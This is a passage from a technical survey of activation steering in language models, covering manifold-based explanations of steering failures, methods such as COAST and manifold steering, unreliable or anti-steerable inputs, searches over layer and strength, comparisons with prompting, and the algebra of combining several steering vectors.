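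Restoring the norm therefore helps only with the first case, which is also the mildest in the residual stream because each block takes a normalised copy of the stream as input.

### Why later layers can mishandle them

Training adjusts a layer's weights to reduce errors on the activations it receives. The training loss does not depend on how the layer would respond to other activations. Suppose one version of a layer outputs its input x unchanged, while a second does the same up to x = 2 and outputs 6x − 10 beyond that. If x is always between 0 and 1 in training, the two versions fit the data equally well. If steering then raises x to 3, the first outputs 3 and the second outputs 8.

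A layer will often produce sensible output for an activation just outside its usual range, because the same weights process ordinary and unusual activations. Training doesn't guarantee this, and it probably becomes less likely as the activation moves further from that range.

An error at one token can then spread through the rest of the answer, as the effect of Prefix Steering does. If the steering continues, it adds a new error at every step.

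Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found signs that the effects of steering can build up over long conversations. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be dismissive and steered it towards compassion over ten turns with a simulated user in distress. When they added the same vector to every token, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn 9, and coherence declined. Repetition stayed stable with a method that edited only selected tokens. In a similar five-turn test of honesty, repetition within answers stayed below 5% with every method, so the build-up does not always occur.

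### The validity-decay model

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this explanation into a formula for how steering strength affects a model. For each question they take two matched answers, A₊ with the concept and A₋ without it, and compute two quantities:

preference = log P(A₊) − log P(A₋)

utility = log(U / (1 − U)), where U = P(A₊) + P(A₋)

Preference measures which of the two answers the model favours. Utility is meant to measure whether the model can still do the task, regardless of the concept.

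The formula also needs a validity factor D, which represents how well the later layers can process the steered activation. It is at most 1 and falls as the activation moves away from the manifold:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how far it can move before validity drops, and p sets how steep the drop is. Positive and negative strengths have separate values for all three. Xu and colleagues then propose:

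preference = (aα + b) D(α) + c

utility = u D(α) + c′

The remaining letters are constants to be fitted. Steering raises preference directly through aα but affects utility only through D. The table shows the result for α₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, a = 1 and u = 3, with the other constants at zero.

| α | Validity D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
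| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

As steering gets stronger, preference rises at first, then falls as the loss of validity outweighs the added effect of steering. In the simplified model by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, however, the probability of the target concept can only rise.

Xu and colleagues assume most of this model: that the manifold exists, that validity falls with distance from it, that stronger steering moves activations further from it on average, and that this movement is the main cause of lost utility. They chose the formula for D because it is smooth and declines gradually.

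They measured preference and utility at a range of steering strengths in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using data on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark. Preference typically rose almost linearly at small strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined on both sides. For difference-of-means vectors, the formulas explained at least 95% of the variation in every dataset.

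The fits are close, but the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and the utility formula has eight, so they could fit many smooth curves. Neither fit uses a measured distance to a manifold. A stricter test would estimate D from the utility data and use it to predict preference, but the model has a separate decay function for each quantity.

The utility measure depends on the probability of two particular answers, so a model that switched to a third, equally sensible answer would score lower. Some of the measured decline could therefore reflect a change of wording rather than a loss of ability.

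Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design SPLIT, which trains steering vectors to keep both matched answers probable while widening the gap between them. On the AxBench concepts in Gemma, SPLIT scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.06 for the difference of means and 1.56 for the best of the other trained vectors. SPLIT's training objective has no term for the manifold, so this improvement does not show that the manifold explanation is right.

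### Paths between ordinary activations

More direct evidence comes from concepts with a natural order. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curve closes into a loop for weekdays and months and stays open for letters and ages.

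They then moved from one answer to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, in 50 steps, both along the curve and along a straight line between the same endpoints. At each step, they replaced the model's activation with the point on the path and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers, averaged over 16 prompts.

The model's answers moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

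To measure how natural these outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the answer probabilities that the model gives without steering. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q was:

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

It is zero when p and q are identical. The table gives the accumulated distance from each steered path to the nearest points on this second curve. Lower values mean more natural outputs, but values can only be compared within a row.

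| Task | Path along the curve | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight path was 2.6 to 3 times as far from natural behaviour as the curved path in every task. Part of the curved path's advantage is built in, because its route from Tuesday to Friday passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday.

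The reverse experiment is therefore more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues started with the desired sequence of answer probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found matched the activation curve more closely than a straight line did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, these paths scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, while the straight line scored 0.42 and 0.24. Since the paths for ages scored well below 1, activations some way off the curve may also produce nearly normal answers.

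In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a similar distortion with numbers. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. They collected activations for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and found that the activations formed a curve.

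They then took activations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300, aiming for a distribution with a mean of 500 and the same spread. By the time the mean reached 500, the distribution had become much wider. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100. The results are plots rather than measured distances, so they show the kind of error more clearly than its size.

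This edit was at the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain, so the widening can't have come from later blocks mishandling an unfamiliar input. A straight line can even be the right path at this point. If the predictions were exact normal distributions with equal spread, averaging their logits would give a normal distribution with the intended mean and the same spread. The model's predictions must differ from this ideal, perhaps in the small probabilities it gives to numbers far from the mean. The experiment is good evidence that straight steering can distort an output, but it does not test whether later layers mishandle unfamiliar inputs.

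### How far steering moves activations

Behavioural traits have no obvious curve to follow, so Herbster and colleagues measured movement along the steering vector instead. They used system prompts to instruct Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion at layer 32 of 64. They compared three methods.

Uniform steering adds αv to every token. The other two first check ρ, the activation's component along the steering vector. A classifier trained on examples supplies a boundary m between the unwanted and the desired behaviour, and the methods leave a token alone if it is already on the desired side. If ρ is below m, they change it as follows:

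- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) sets ρ to μ₊ + ασ₊, where μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of ρ in the desired examples.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) adds 2α(m − ρ) to ρ, so α = 1 reflects the activation across the boundary.

If m is 0, StMP with α = 1 moves a token from −3 to 3 and another from −0.5 to 0.5. StTP moves both to the same target.

The distances in the table are measured in standard deviations along the steering vector, over the first 50 tokens of each answer. Each is the approximate maximum across all the strengths tested. The scores are out of 100 and come from each method's best setting.

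| Method | Honesty: distance | Honesty: score | Honesty: coherence | Compassion: distance | Compassion: score | Compassion: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50 | 80 | 93 | 100 | 71 | 95 |
| StTP | 15 | 66 | 92 | Near 0 | 77 | 95 |
| StMP | 15 | 54 | 93 | Near 0 | 78 | 95 |

With the harmful system prompt and no steering, honesty was 31 and compassion was 20. Uniform steering moved activations much further than the selective methods for both traits. It had the largest effect on honesty, but the selective methods worked better for compassion. The total size of the change in activations, in any direction, grew with α under uniform steering and stayed comparatively flat under the two selective methods.

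The selective methods have low averages partly because they don't edit every token. For honesty, StTP worked best at α = 36, so each token it edits ends up 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest example.

The reference examples are averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens, so a distance of 50 standard deviations is less extreme than it sounds. A large distance along one direction shows that the activation is unusual, but does not measure how far it is from the manifold.

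### Following a learned manifold

The experiments on weekdays and months suggest replacing the straight line with a learned path. Manifold steering, as Wurgaft and colleagues call it, has five steps:

1. Collect activations for every value of the concept, such as all seven days.
2. Compress them to 64 dimensions and average them for each value.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the averages, so that each point on the curve has a coordinate.
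4. Find the coordinates of the starting value and the target value.
5. Move the coordinate gradually from one to the other, and replace the model's activation with the matching point on the curve.

The user needs labelled examples of every value and must know their order and whether they form a loop. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted two-dimensional surfaces to activations for a grid and a cylinder that the model had learned from its prompt. On the grid, they could change the horizontal position with little effect on the vertical one. The method also worked in a small video model of a car on a hill. These concepts all have a clear structure, but nobody knows in advance what shape honesty or humour has, or whether a single curve could represent it.

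In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) removed the need for labels on individual prompts and for a known order. They trained a small network, an encoder, to give activations new coordinates in which two activations are close if the model gives similar answer probabilities for them. A straight path in the new coordinates corresponds to a curved path through the original activations. The user still has to list the possible answers and run the model on many prompts to obtain their probabilities.

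On the same four tasks, this method reliably reached the target answer. Its intermediate outputs were 12 times as natural as those of the earlier methods on weekdays and 2.4 times as natural on months, but less natural on letters and ages, which have more possible answers. Because each task has only a few hundred facts in about 21 phrasings, Oozeer and colleagues describe the learned shape as a useful approximation and do not claim that a true smooth manifold exists.

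Another option is to skip steering when the prompt is unfamiliar. COBRAS measures how close a prompt's activation is to those of the examples used to build the steering. If it isn't close enough, judged against held-out prompts of the intended kind, COBRAS weakens or skips the steering. Dalili and colleagues, who developed the method, report that the full version largely preserves performance on unrelated tasks. The check protects prompts that steering was not designed for, but it does not provide a better way to steer the prompts that need it.

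### Limiting collateral change

COAST, short for Collateral-damage Minimizing Activation Steering, doesn't try to learn a manifold. It keeps the activation's length and moves it to a chosen angular concept score, then looks for the least disruptive of the many activations that meet both conditions. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, developed it. (They are a different group from the one behind TopoSteer.)

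With the original activation h, the new activation x and the steering vector s all scaled to length 1, COAST minimises:

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and sᵀx = γ

The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary activations. It makes a change expensive in directions where ordinary activations tend to be large, on the assumption that the model uses those directions for many other features. The algorithm works as follows:

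1. Rotate h straight towards s until the score reaches γ.
2. Compute the direction in which the damage falls fastest.
3. Remove any part of that direction that would change the length or the score.
4. Take a small step, then repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Restore the activation's original length.

Suppose s = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.71, 0.71), and the target score is 0.6. A plain rotation gives (0.6, 0.57, 0.57). If Σ makes changes to the second entry nine times as damaging as changes to the third, COAST ends near (0.6, 0.67, 0.44) instead. The damage from the second and third entries falls from 0.20 to about 0.08 because COAST barely changes the second entry and reduces the third more.

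COAST does not necessarily keep the activation closer to the distribution. Even a small change makes an activation unusual if it is in a direction where ordinary activations vary little, yet COAST, which weights its penalty by Σ, penalises such changes only lightly. A method designed to keep activations typical would do roughly the opposite and penalise those changes most. Manifold steering moves activations in the ways they normally vary, while COAST tends to avoid disturbing those directions, so the two methods make different assumptions about what causes the damage.

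COAST made generation 0.9% to 4% slower than no steering. It also requires a sample of ordinary activations and a matrix Σ for each layer it edits. For a stream of 4,096 numbers, each Σ has nearly 17 million entries. The user still has to choose the target score and the search settings.

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on refusal in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They report accuracy on general benchmarks up to 20% higher than with plain addition at the same level of steering success. The differences between COAST and plain rotation were small, and this comparison is fairer because both methods preserve length. On Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy was 60.4% with COAST and 60.1% with rotation; on Llama-3.1-8B, it was 65.7% with COAST and 66.0% with rotation. Steering success was slightly higher with COAST on three of the four models. Most of COAST's advantage over addition may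 therefore come from the rotation rather than from the use of Σ.

They also found correlations stronger than −0.9 between damage and accuracy on all six benchmarks in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, the data combined weak and strong edits, and a stronger edit would tend to increase damage and lower accuracy even if Σ were a poor guide to which directions matter.

### Does leaving the distribution cause the failures?

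If it does, edits that leave the distribution should do harm, and edits that stay inside should not. Neither prediction holds without exceptions.

In Herbster and colleagues' honesty test on Qwen, steering moved activations a long way with little harm to the text. Uniform steering worked best at α = 5, the highest strength tested, where the distance was around 50 standard deviations. Coherence was 93, compared with 95 for the model with an honest prompt and no steering. Lengthening activations can also be harmless. When Aparin and Gaintseva made them 20% longer than normal at a low concept score, perplexity barely changed.

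Manifold steering also puts ordinary activations into prompts they do not fit. The outputs still changed in an orderly way, but the edit came late in the model and the answer was a single token, so the conflict with the prompt had little opportunity to affect the output. The same activation might disrupt the output more at an earlier layer or in a long answer.

Some steering failures do not require an unfamiliar activation. The simplified model by Taimeskhanov and colleagues has no later layers that could mishandle one, yet strong steering still reduces its output to a few words, and even weak steering slightly reduces its general performance. Steering can also fail by having no effect. After Billa's edit at a middle layer, for example, the model still placed Big Ben in London. Incoherent text at a strength too small to make the activations unusual would be a stronger counterexample, but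 none of the strength sweeps described so far produced it.

The distance an edit moves activations also doesn't reliably predict how much damage it does. In Herbster and colleagues' honesty tests on Llama-3.3-70B, StTP moved activations about a third as far along the steering vector as uniform steering, but MMLU accuracy fell by about 16 points with StTP and 13 with uniform steering. The comparison is imperfect because they measured the distances on the honesty prompts, not on MMLU. Many neutral tokens in Llama fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, and StTP probably moved those a long way even though they needed no correction.

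In Aparin and Gaintseva's test of extra turns, turns towards directions in which activations normally vary a lot did the most damage, and random turns did the least. This result is harder to explain by distance alone. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, the random turns should have done more damage, because activations rarely vary much in a random direction. Movement within the normal range of variation can evidently do more harm, probably because the model uses the high-variation directions to represent the rest of the context.

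## Why one setting works for some prompts and concepts and fails for others

A vector, layer and strength that work well on average can still push many individual answers the wrong way. In a 2024 study of contrastive activation addition on multiple-choice questions, Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that the effect varied widely from input to input and that some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Researchers still disagree about the cause. A better search for the layer and strength would fix some of these failures, but others may occur because no single direction represents the concept in every prompt.

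### Inputs that steering moves the wrong way

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, took over the measure from the 2024 study. For each question, they calculated:

effect = preference with steering − preference without steering

The preference is again the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other answer. If it changes linearly with α, the effect of steering at α = 1 equals the steerability. Steering lowers the preference on anti-steerable questions, but the model may still favour the matching answer, as when the preference falls from 1.0 to 0.4.

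Braun and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets, each about one behaviour. For each dataset, they built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500. They steered at layer 13, mostly with α = 1. About a third of all test questions were anti-steerable, as in the 2024 study, but the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

According to Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Tan and colleagues also found that spurious biases contributed substantially to the effect of steering on individual inputs. For example, a vector may be biased towards one answer token. Suppose it raises the preference for the matching answer by 0.5 because of the concept, but also raises "Yes" by 1 relative to "No". The effect is then 1.5 when the matching answer is "Yes" and −0.5 when it is "No". If the two cases are equally common, the average effect is 0.5, but half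 of the questions are anti-steerable. Reporting the results separately for each answer would reveal the bias.

Braun and colleagues compared seven types of training prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. All seven produced a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. But vectors built from the same questions with different prompt types were sometimes nearly perpendicular, with cosines as low as 0.07. Collecting more examples of the same type would not have helped much, because repeated samples of 200 or more examples gave nearly identical vectors.

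### Directional agreement and separation

Some datasets were much easier to steer than others, and two properties of their activations predicted which. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences averaged to produce it. LayerNavigator uses the same quantity as its consistency term. For example, if one dataset has the differences (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2), and another has (2, 4) and (2, −4), both give the steering vector (2, 0). The agreement is about 0.995 in the first dataset but only 0.45 in the second, where the vector matches neither difference well.

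The other property is how well the steering vector separates activations with the behaviour from activations without it:

d′ = distance between the two averages along v / standard deviation within the groups

Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations so that the averages were at 1 and −1, which is 2 apart. If the values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and about 2% of examples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% do. Datasets with high agreement and high separation had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

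Bas and Novak found no link between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045). However, they describe their measure as the average difference between positive and negative activations, with no correction for scatter. Two groups whose averages are far apart can still overlap heavily, so the studies do not necessarily conflict.

In the thesis that extends this work, Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable because adding a constant vector is too simple for concepts that the model represents non-linearly. The evidence fits this explanation but does not establish it, because all the tests used one model and one layer. A concept whose activation differences point in inconsistent directions at layer 13 may have a more consistent direction elsewhere in the model.

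### Rewording the question

In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) looked for small changes to a question that would make steering fail. They steered five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters towards six personas, and tested each on 100 yes/no questions. They extracted directions in four ways: the difference of means, principal component analysis (the direction in which the training activations vary most), a linear classifier, and ODESteer, which adapts its edit to the activation.

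These were deliberate attacks rather than ordinary paraphrases. Each attack had four steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much this lowers the steered model's probability of giving the matching answer.
2. Starting with the most important word, try replacements such as synonyms, misspellings or words suggested by another language model.
3. Discard any replacement that changes the meaning too much, according to a sentence-similarity model.
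4. Keep the replacement that lowers the probability most, and continue until the probability is below 0.3.

Most attacks succeeded, and the average probability usually ended near or below 0.25. This result partly follows from the stopping rule, because the search continues until the probability falls below 0.3 or no replacements remain.

Le and Le report no attacks on unsteered models, so the success rate does not show how much of the weakness comes from steering. In the largest model, the average probability of the conscientious answer was 0.94 without steering and 0.93 with a difference-of-means vector. Attacking the steered model lowered it to 0.14. Steering had not raised the probability, so the fall mostly reflects how easily rewording changes the model's own answer.

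Their measure of directional robustness is more informative because it compares the steered and unsteered models on the same reworded question. It is the share of questions on which steering still raises the preference for the matching answer. Suppose a rewording changes the unsteered preference from 2 to −3 and the steered preference from 2.5 to −2. The attack has succeeded, even though the effect of steering has grown from 0.5 to 1.

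Some vectors did fail by this measure. For Qwen3-14B and the self-improvement persona, directional robustness with principal component analysis fell from 0.74 to 0.10. This is the "up to 64%" drop in the abstract, which is in percentage points, although the full results include a drop of 65 points. No extraction method was consistently robust.

In many other settings, the share was exactly 0.50 before and after the attack. Le and Le interpret this as steering that was already at chance and so could not get worse. But a vector that favours "Yes" regardless of the question would also score 0.50 if the matching answer were "Yes" half the time. Some of these vectors may therefore have shifted the answer token without steering the persona.

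Rewording also changed which layer LayerNavigator selected. When Le and Le attacked the training questions by rewording them and reran LayerNavigator, the selected layer moved by up to 17 positions according to the abstract and up to 21 in the full results. For the difference of means on Qwen3-14B, the layer selected for conscientiousness was one position from the best layer on the original questions and 15 away on the reworded ones. For the same persona in the largest model, the distance between the selected and best layers fell from 23 to 5. Building the vector from reworded questions restored some of the effect for the difference of means and principal component analysis in the larger models, but LayerNavigator often failed to find the layer where these vectors worked best.

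### Searching for layer and strength together

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find, because the best layer and strength differ from concept to concept. (Rank-1 steering means steering with a single direction.) Researchers who test every concept at the same layer may therefore conclude that a concept cannot be steered when they have only tuned the method poorly. The paper disputes the idea that most steering failures come from the representation.

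They searched for both settings at once, for 20 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. In each trial, the model answered 100 questions at one layer and strength, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100:

utility = (concept score + coherence) / 2

Nine strengths and 80 layers give 720 possible combinations for Llama. Robertson and colleagues allowed 50 trials and used an optimiser that uses the results of earlier trials to predict which settings are likely to score well. On Gemma-3-27B, the optimiser needed about 15 trials on average to do better than a fixed grid of 39 settings.

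Choosing promising layers in advance made the search faster still. At each layer, Robertson and colleagues measured how well the differences between paired examples agreed at the last token of the prompt, then searched only the 15 layers with the highest agreement. This cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of a run's best utility from 13.7, when searching all layers, to 8.2. The best utility barely changed on average, but it fell noticeably for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

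The saving shows that activations can guide a search, but we need the best score found to judge whether a good setting exists. Averaged over the 20 concepts, the best utility was 87.2 in Gemma-3-27B, 78.0 in Llama and 74.6 in Gemma-2-2B. A perfectly coherent answer that ignores the concept scores 50, so the best result for "evil" in Gemma-2-2B, 55.3, is hardly a success. A high score can also overstate the effect of steering. The best setting for "professional" in Llama was a weak edit at layer 5, but an assistant model usually sounds professional anyway, so steering may have contributed little.

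These scores are also slightly optimistic, because the search chose the settings on the same questions used to report the results. The best setting also depends on the judge model. When Robertson and colleagues had three judge models score the same answers from Gemma-3-27B, the three sets of scores gave the same best setting for only 9 of the 20 concepts, though the judges' utility scores for the concepts were strongly correlated.

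Their results best support the claim about search effort in Gemma-3-27B, where 16 of 20 concepts scored above 84. In the other two models, several concepts scored well below 84 even after a search over both settings, so poor tuning does not explain every failure.

### Concepts whose direction changes with the question

To explain the remaining differences, Robertson and colleagues introduced concept granularity. They had built each vector from 500 differences, using five pairs of contrasting instructions on each of 100 questions. Granularity compares how well the differences agree within a question with how well they agree overall:

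granularity = average cosine between differences from the same question / average cosine between all differences

Suppose two questions are each combined with two instruction pairs. Both differences for the first question are (1, 0), and both for the second are (0, 1). The cosine is 1 for the two pairs of differences that share a question and 0 for the other four pairs, so the overall average is 0.33 and the granularity is 3. The steering vector, (0.5, 0.5), is 45 degrees from each question's direction. If all four differences were (1, 0), the granularity would be 1 and the vector would point in the right direction for both questions.

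However, a granularity of 1 does not guarantee a good vector. If the average cosine is 0.2 both within questions and overall, the ratio is 1 even though the differences are poorly aligned.

Concepts with higher granularity tended to have a lower best utility, with a correlation of −0.46 across the 60 combinations of model and concept. This is described as a Pearson correlation in the abstract but as a rank correlation in the main text. The relationship is moderate either way, and differences between the three models may explain part of it. Searches also tended to be slower for concepts with higher granularity.

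Robertson and colleagues then split the variation in direction by source. On average, the question accounted for 42%, the instructions for 16%, and particular combinations of the two for the other 42%. That last share includes accidental variation, because each combination had only one difference. Concepts that depended heavily on the question in one model tended to do so in the others, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.87. This suggests that the pattern is more than noise in one set of activations.

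Robertson and colleagues tried to correct for the problem by rebuilding the vectors for eight concepts. Giving more weight to consistent instructions changed the utility by 0.1 points, and dropping the least consistent instructions lowered it by 0.7. Steering along the main direction in which questions differed lowered it by 18.8, because that direction had little to do with the concept. They conclude that no single vector can remove the problem, but three alternatives are limited evidence for such a strong claim.

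It is also unclear how much a changing direction harms steering. A humorous answer about cooking may differ from a plain one in its cooking vocabulary as well as its humour, so part of the measured change could come from the topic. Gemma-3-27B also reached high utilities for most concepts even though the question accounted for 38% of the variation in that model, so a single vector can evidently work without closely matching every question's direction.

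### Curvature and sharp directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, trace unreliable steering to a small part of the steering vector. They define a loss that is low when the steered model is likely to begin its answer with a suitable token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They then measure the curvature of this loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the steering vector changes. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to v, then for a step of length t along a unit direction u:

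change in loss ≈ t × slope along u + ½t² × uᵀHu

The last factor, uᵀHu, is the curvature along u. For a step of 0.2, the curved term is 2 if the curvature is 100 and 0.02 if it is 1. Azizi and colleagues call the directions with the greatest curvature "sharp". They argue that the later layers amplify changes along these directions strongly and by different amounts for different inputs, which makes the effect on behaviour erratic.

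Their remedy is to remove the part of the steering vector that lies along the 15 sharpest directions, e₁ to e₁₅:

v_clean = v − Σ (v · eᵢ)eᵢ

The removed part typically makes up 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. For example, if a vector has length 10 and the sharp part makes up 4% of its squared length, removing that part takes away a component of length 2 and leaves a vector of length 9.8 that has a cosine of 0.98 with the original. Estimating the sharp directions takes 12 prompts and about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics card.

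Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. Steering with the sharp part alone gave anti-steering rates between 53% and 100% in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. In open-ended generation, the cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 conditions.

The anti-steering rates are not comparable with the one third that Braun and colleagues found. Azizi and colleagues' formula counts an input as anti-steered if the steered model gives the unwanted token a higher probability than the target token. An input could therefore count as anti-steered even though steering raised the target's probability, if the unsteered model had given the unwanted token a much higher probability than the target.

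The vectors may also have been noisy, since each came from only 20 pairs of examples. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample. Removing the sharp part may therefore have corrected an estimation error that a larger training set would have avoided. Comparing the original and cleaned vectors at 20 and 500 pairs would test this.

These results offer only limited support for the view that failures lie in the representation. The later layers do respond very unevenly to different directions at any strength. But the cleaned vector worked better and is still a single vector, so the fault in these cases was in how the original vector was built, not in steering the concept with one direction.

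### Separating poor tuning from a real limit

To tell these causes apart, a researcher could change one part of the intervention at a time and see what restores the effect.

| Change to the intervention | Likely cause if steering now works |
|---|---|
| Search layer and strength together for the concept | Poor tuning |
| Rebuild the vector with more examples, or remove its sharp part, and search again | A poor vector |
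| Keep the vector but choose the layer and strength for each question | No single setting suits every question |
| Build separate vectors for different groups of questions | One vector cannot serve the whole concept |

The researcher would have to score every step on questions not used in the search, and could also test whether a prompt that asks for the behaviour works. If the prompt works but even separate vectors fail, the model can produce the behaviour and the steering method is the limit. If the prompt fails too, the model may lack the ability, or the score may be unsuitable.

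None of these studies runs all four tests on the same concepts. Robertson and colleagues cover the first two, and Bas and Novak write that Tan and colleagues could not steer many behaviours even when they swept across layers and strengths. The best evidence on the other two tests comes from Gadgil and colleagues, who found that choosing the layer for each input helped, and choosing the vector for each input helped more. This suggests that one direction does not suit every question equally well. The questions were multiple-choice, though, and a less than ideal vector may still work well enough.

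### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is also the obvious alternative to steering. Robertson and colleagues scored both with the same judge on Gemma-3-27B. They tried five prompts per concept and reported the average and best scores. The table gives the results for seven of the 20 concepts.

| Concept | Granularity | Best steering | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinating | 0.73 | 91.3 | 89.6 | 92.1 |
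| Apathetic | 0.82 | 74.2 | 63.7 | 76.4 |
| Sycophantic | 0.97 | 84.8 | 77.6 | 83.9 |
| Self-deprecating | 1.01 | 76.2 | 68.4 | 78.7 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1.06 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 90.2 |
| Numerical | 1.15 | 87.8 | 83.1 | 87.5 |
| References to media | 1.18 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 91.5 |

Steering beat the average prompt for 10 of the 20 concepts and the best prompt for three. Averaged over all 20, the best steering setting scored 87.2, the average prompt 86.0 and the best prompt 89.3. The best prompt is the fairer comparison, since the steering scores also come from the best of many trials.

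The prompting scores also explain some apparent steering failures. "Apathetic" had the lowest steering score of all 20 concepts, but prompting did even worse on average, and the prompted answers scored only 46 for coherence. An apathetic answer makes little effort to address the question, so the judge probably marks it down whether steering or prompting produced it. The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether one vector can represent apathy.

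Bas and Novak found a much larger gap when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five categories. Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting, and 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with roughly 80. Scores for the behaviour itself depended on the category.

| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
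| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot easily supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life.

However, they only partly tuned steering. They tested strengths from 1 to 20 but always edited layer 15, and they built each vector from only ten prompts, each paired with 20 questions. They describe the coherence figure as an aggregate "across all trials". If those trials cover every strength, they include many strengths that nobody would use, since coherence approached zero at the high end. For example, a vector with a coherence of 90 at five strengths and 36 at the other fifteen would average 49.5. Prompting has no strength setting that can be far too high, so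 averaging over all strengths puts steering at a disadvantage.

The gap of almost 40 points is therefore weak evidence of what a well-tuned vector can do. The category ranking is more convincing, because character types reached higher peak scores than public figures when Bas and Novak varied the strength. But a search over layers could change that ranking, because layer 15 may not be the best layer for public figures.

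## What happens when several steering vectors are added

A user may want several changes at once, such as answers that are both brief and in German. The simplest approach is to build a steering vector for each concept and add them all:

h ← h + Σ αₖvₖ

Here vₖ is the vector for concept k and αₖ is its strength. Adding the vectors requires no further training, but each vector may change the effect of the others, a problem called interference. Some interference comes from the angles between the vectors, and some arises in the layers after the edit.

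### The algebra of a sum

Suppose every vector has length 1. The dot product of the sum with vⱼ gives the total push along concept j:

push along vⱼ = αⱼ + Σ αₖ cos(vⱼ, vₖ), summed over the other vectors

The squared length of the whole edit is:

length² = Σ αₖ² + 2 Σ αⱼαₖ cos(vⱼ, vₖ), with the second sum over all pairs

The table applies both formulas to two vectors added at a strength of 4.

| Cosine between the vectors | Push along each concept | Length of the edit |
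|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.9 |

Each concept gets half the push the user asked for when the cosine between the two vectors is −0.5, and 1.5 times the requested push when the cosine is 0.5. The stronger push may ruin the text if the requested strength of 4 was already close to the limit.

A user who knows the cosines can correct the strengths. At a cosine of −0.5, a strength of 8 for each vector restores the push of 4 but doubles the length of the edit from 4 to 8. As the cosine approaches −1, as it might for "formal" and "casual", the strengths needed grow without limit.

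Vectors at right angles leave each other's push alone, but the edit still gets longer. For K such vectors, each at strength α:

length = α√K

Four vectors at a strength of 4 therefore move the activation by 8. Keeping the total at 4 would mean halving every strength. Averaging the four vectors instead of summing them gives an edit of length 2, but pushes the activation by only 1 for each concept.

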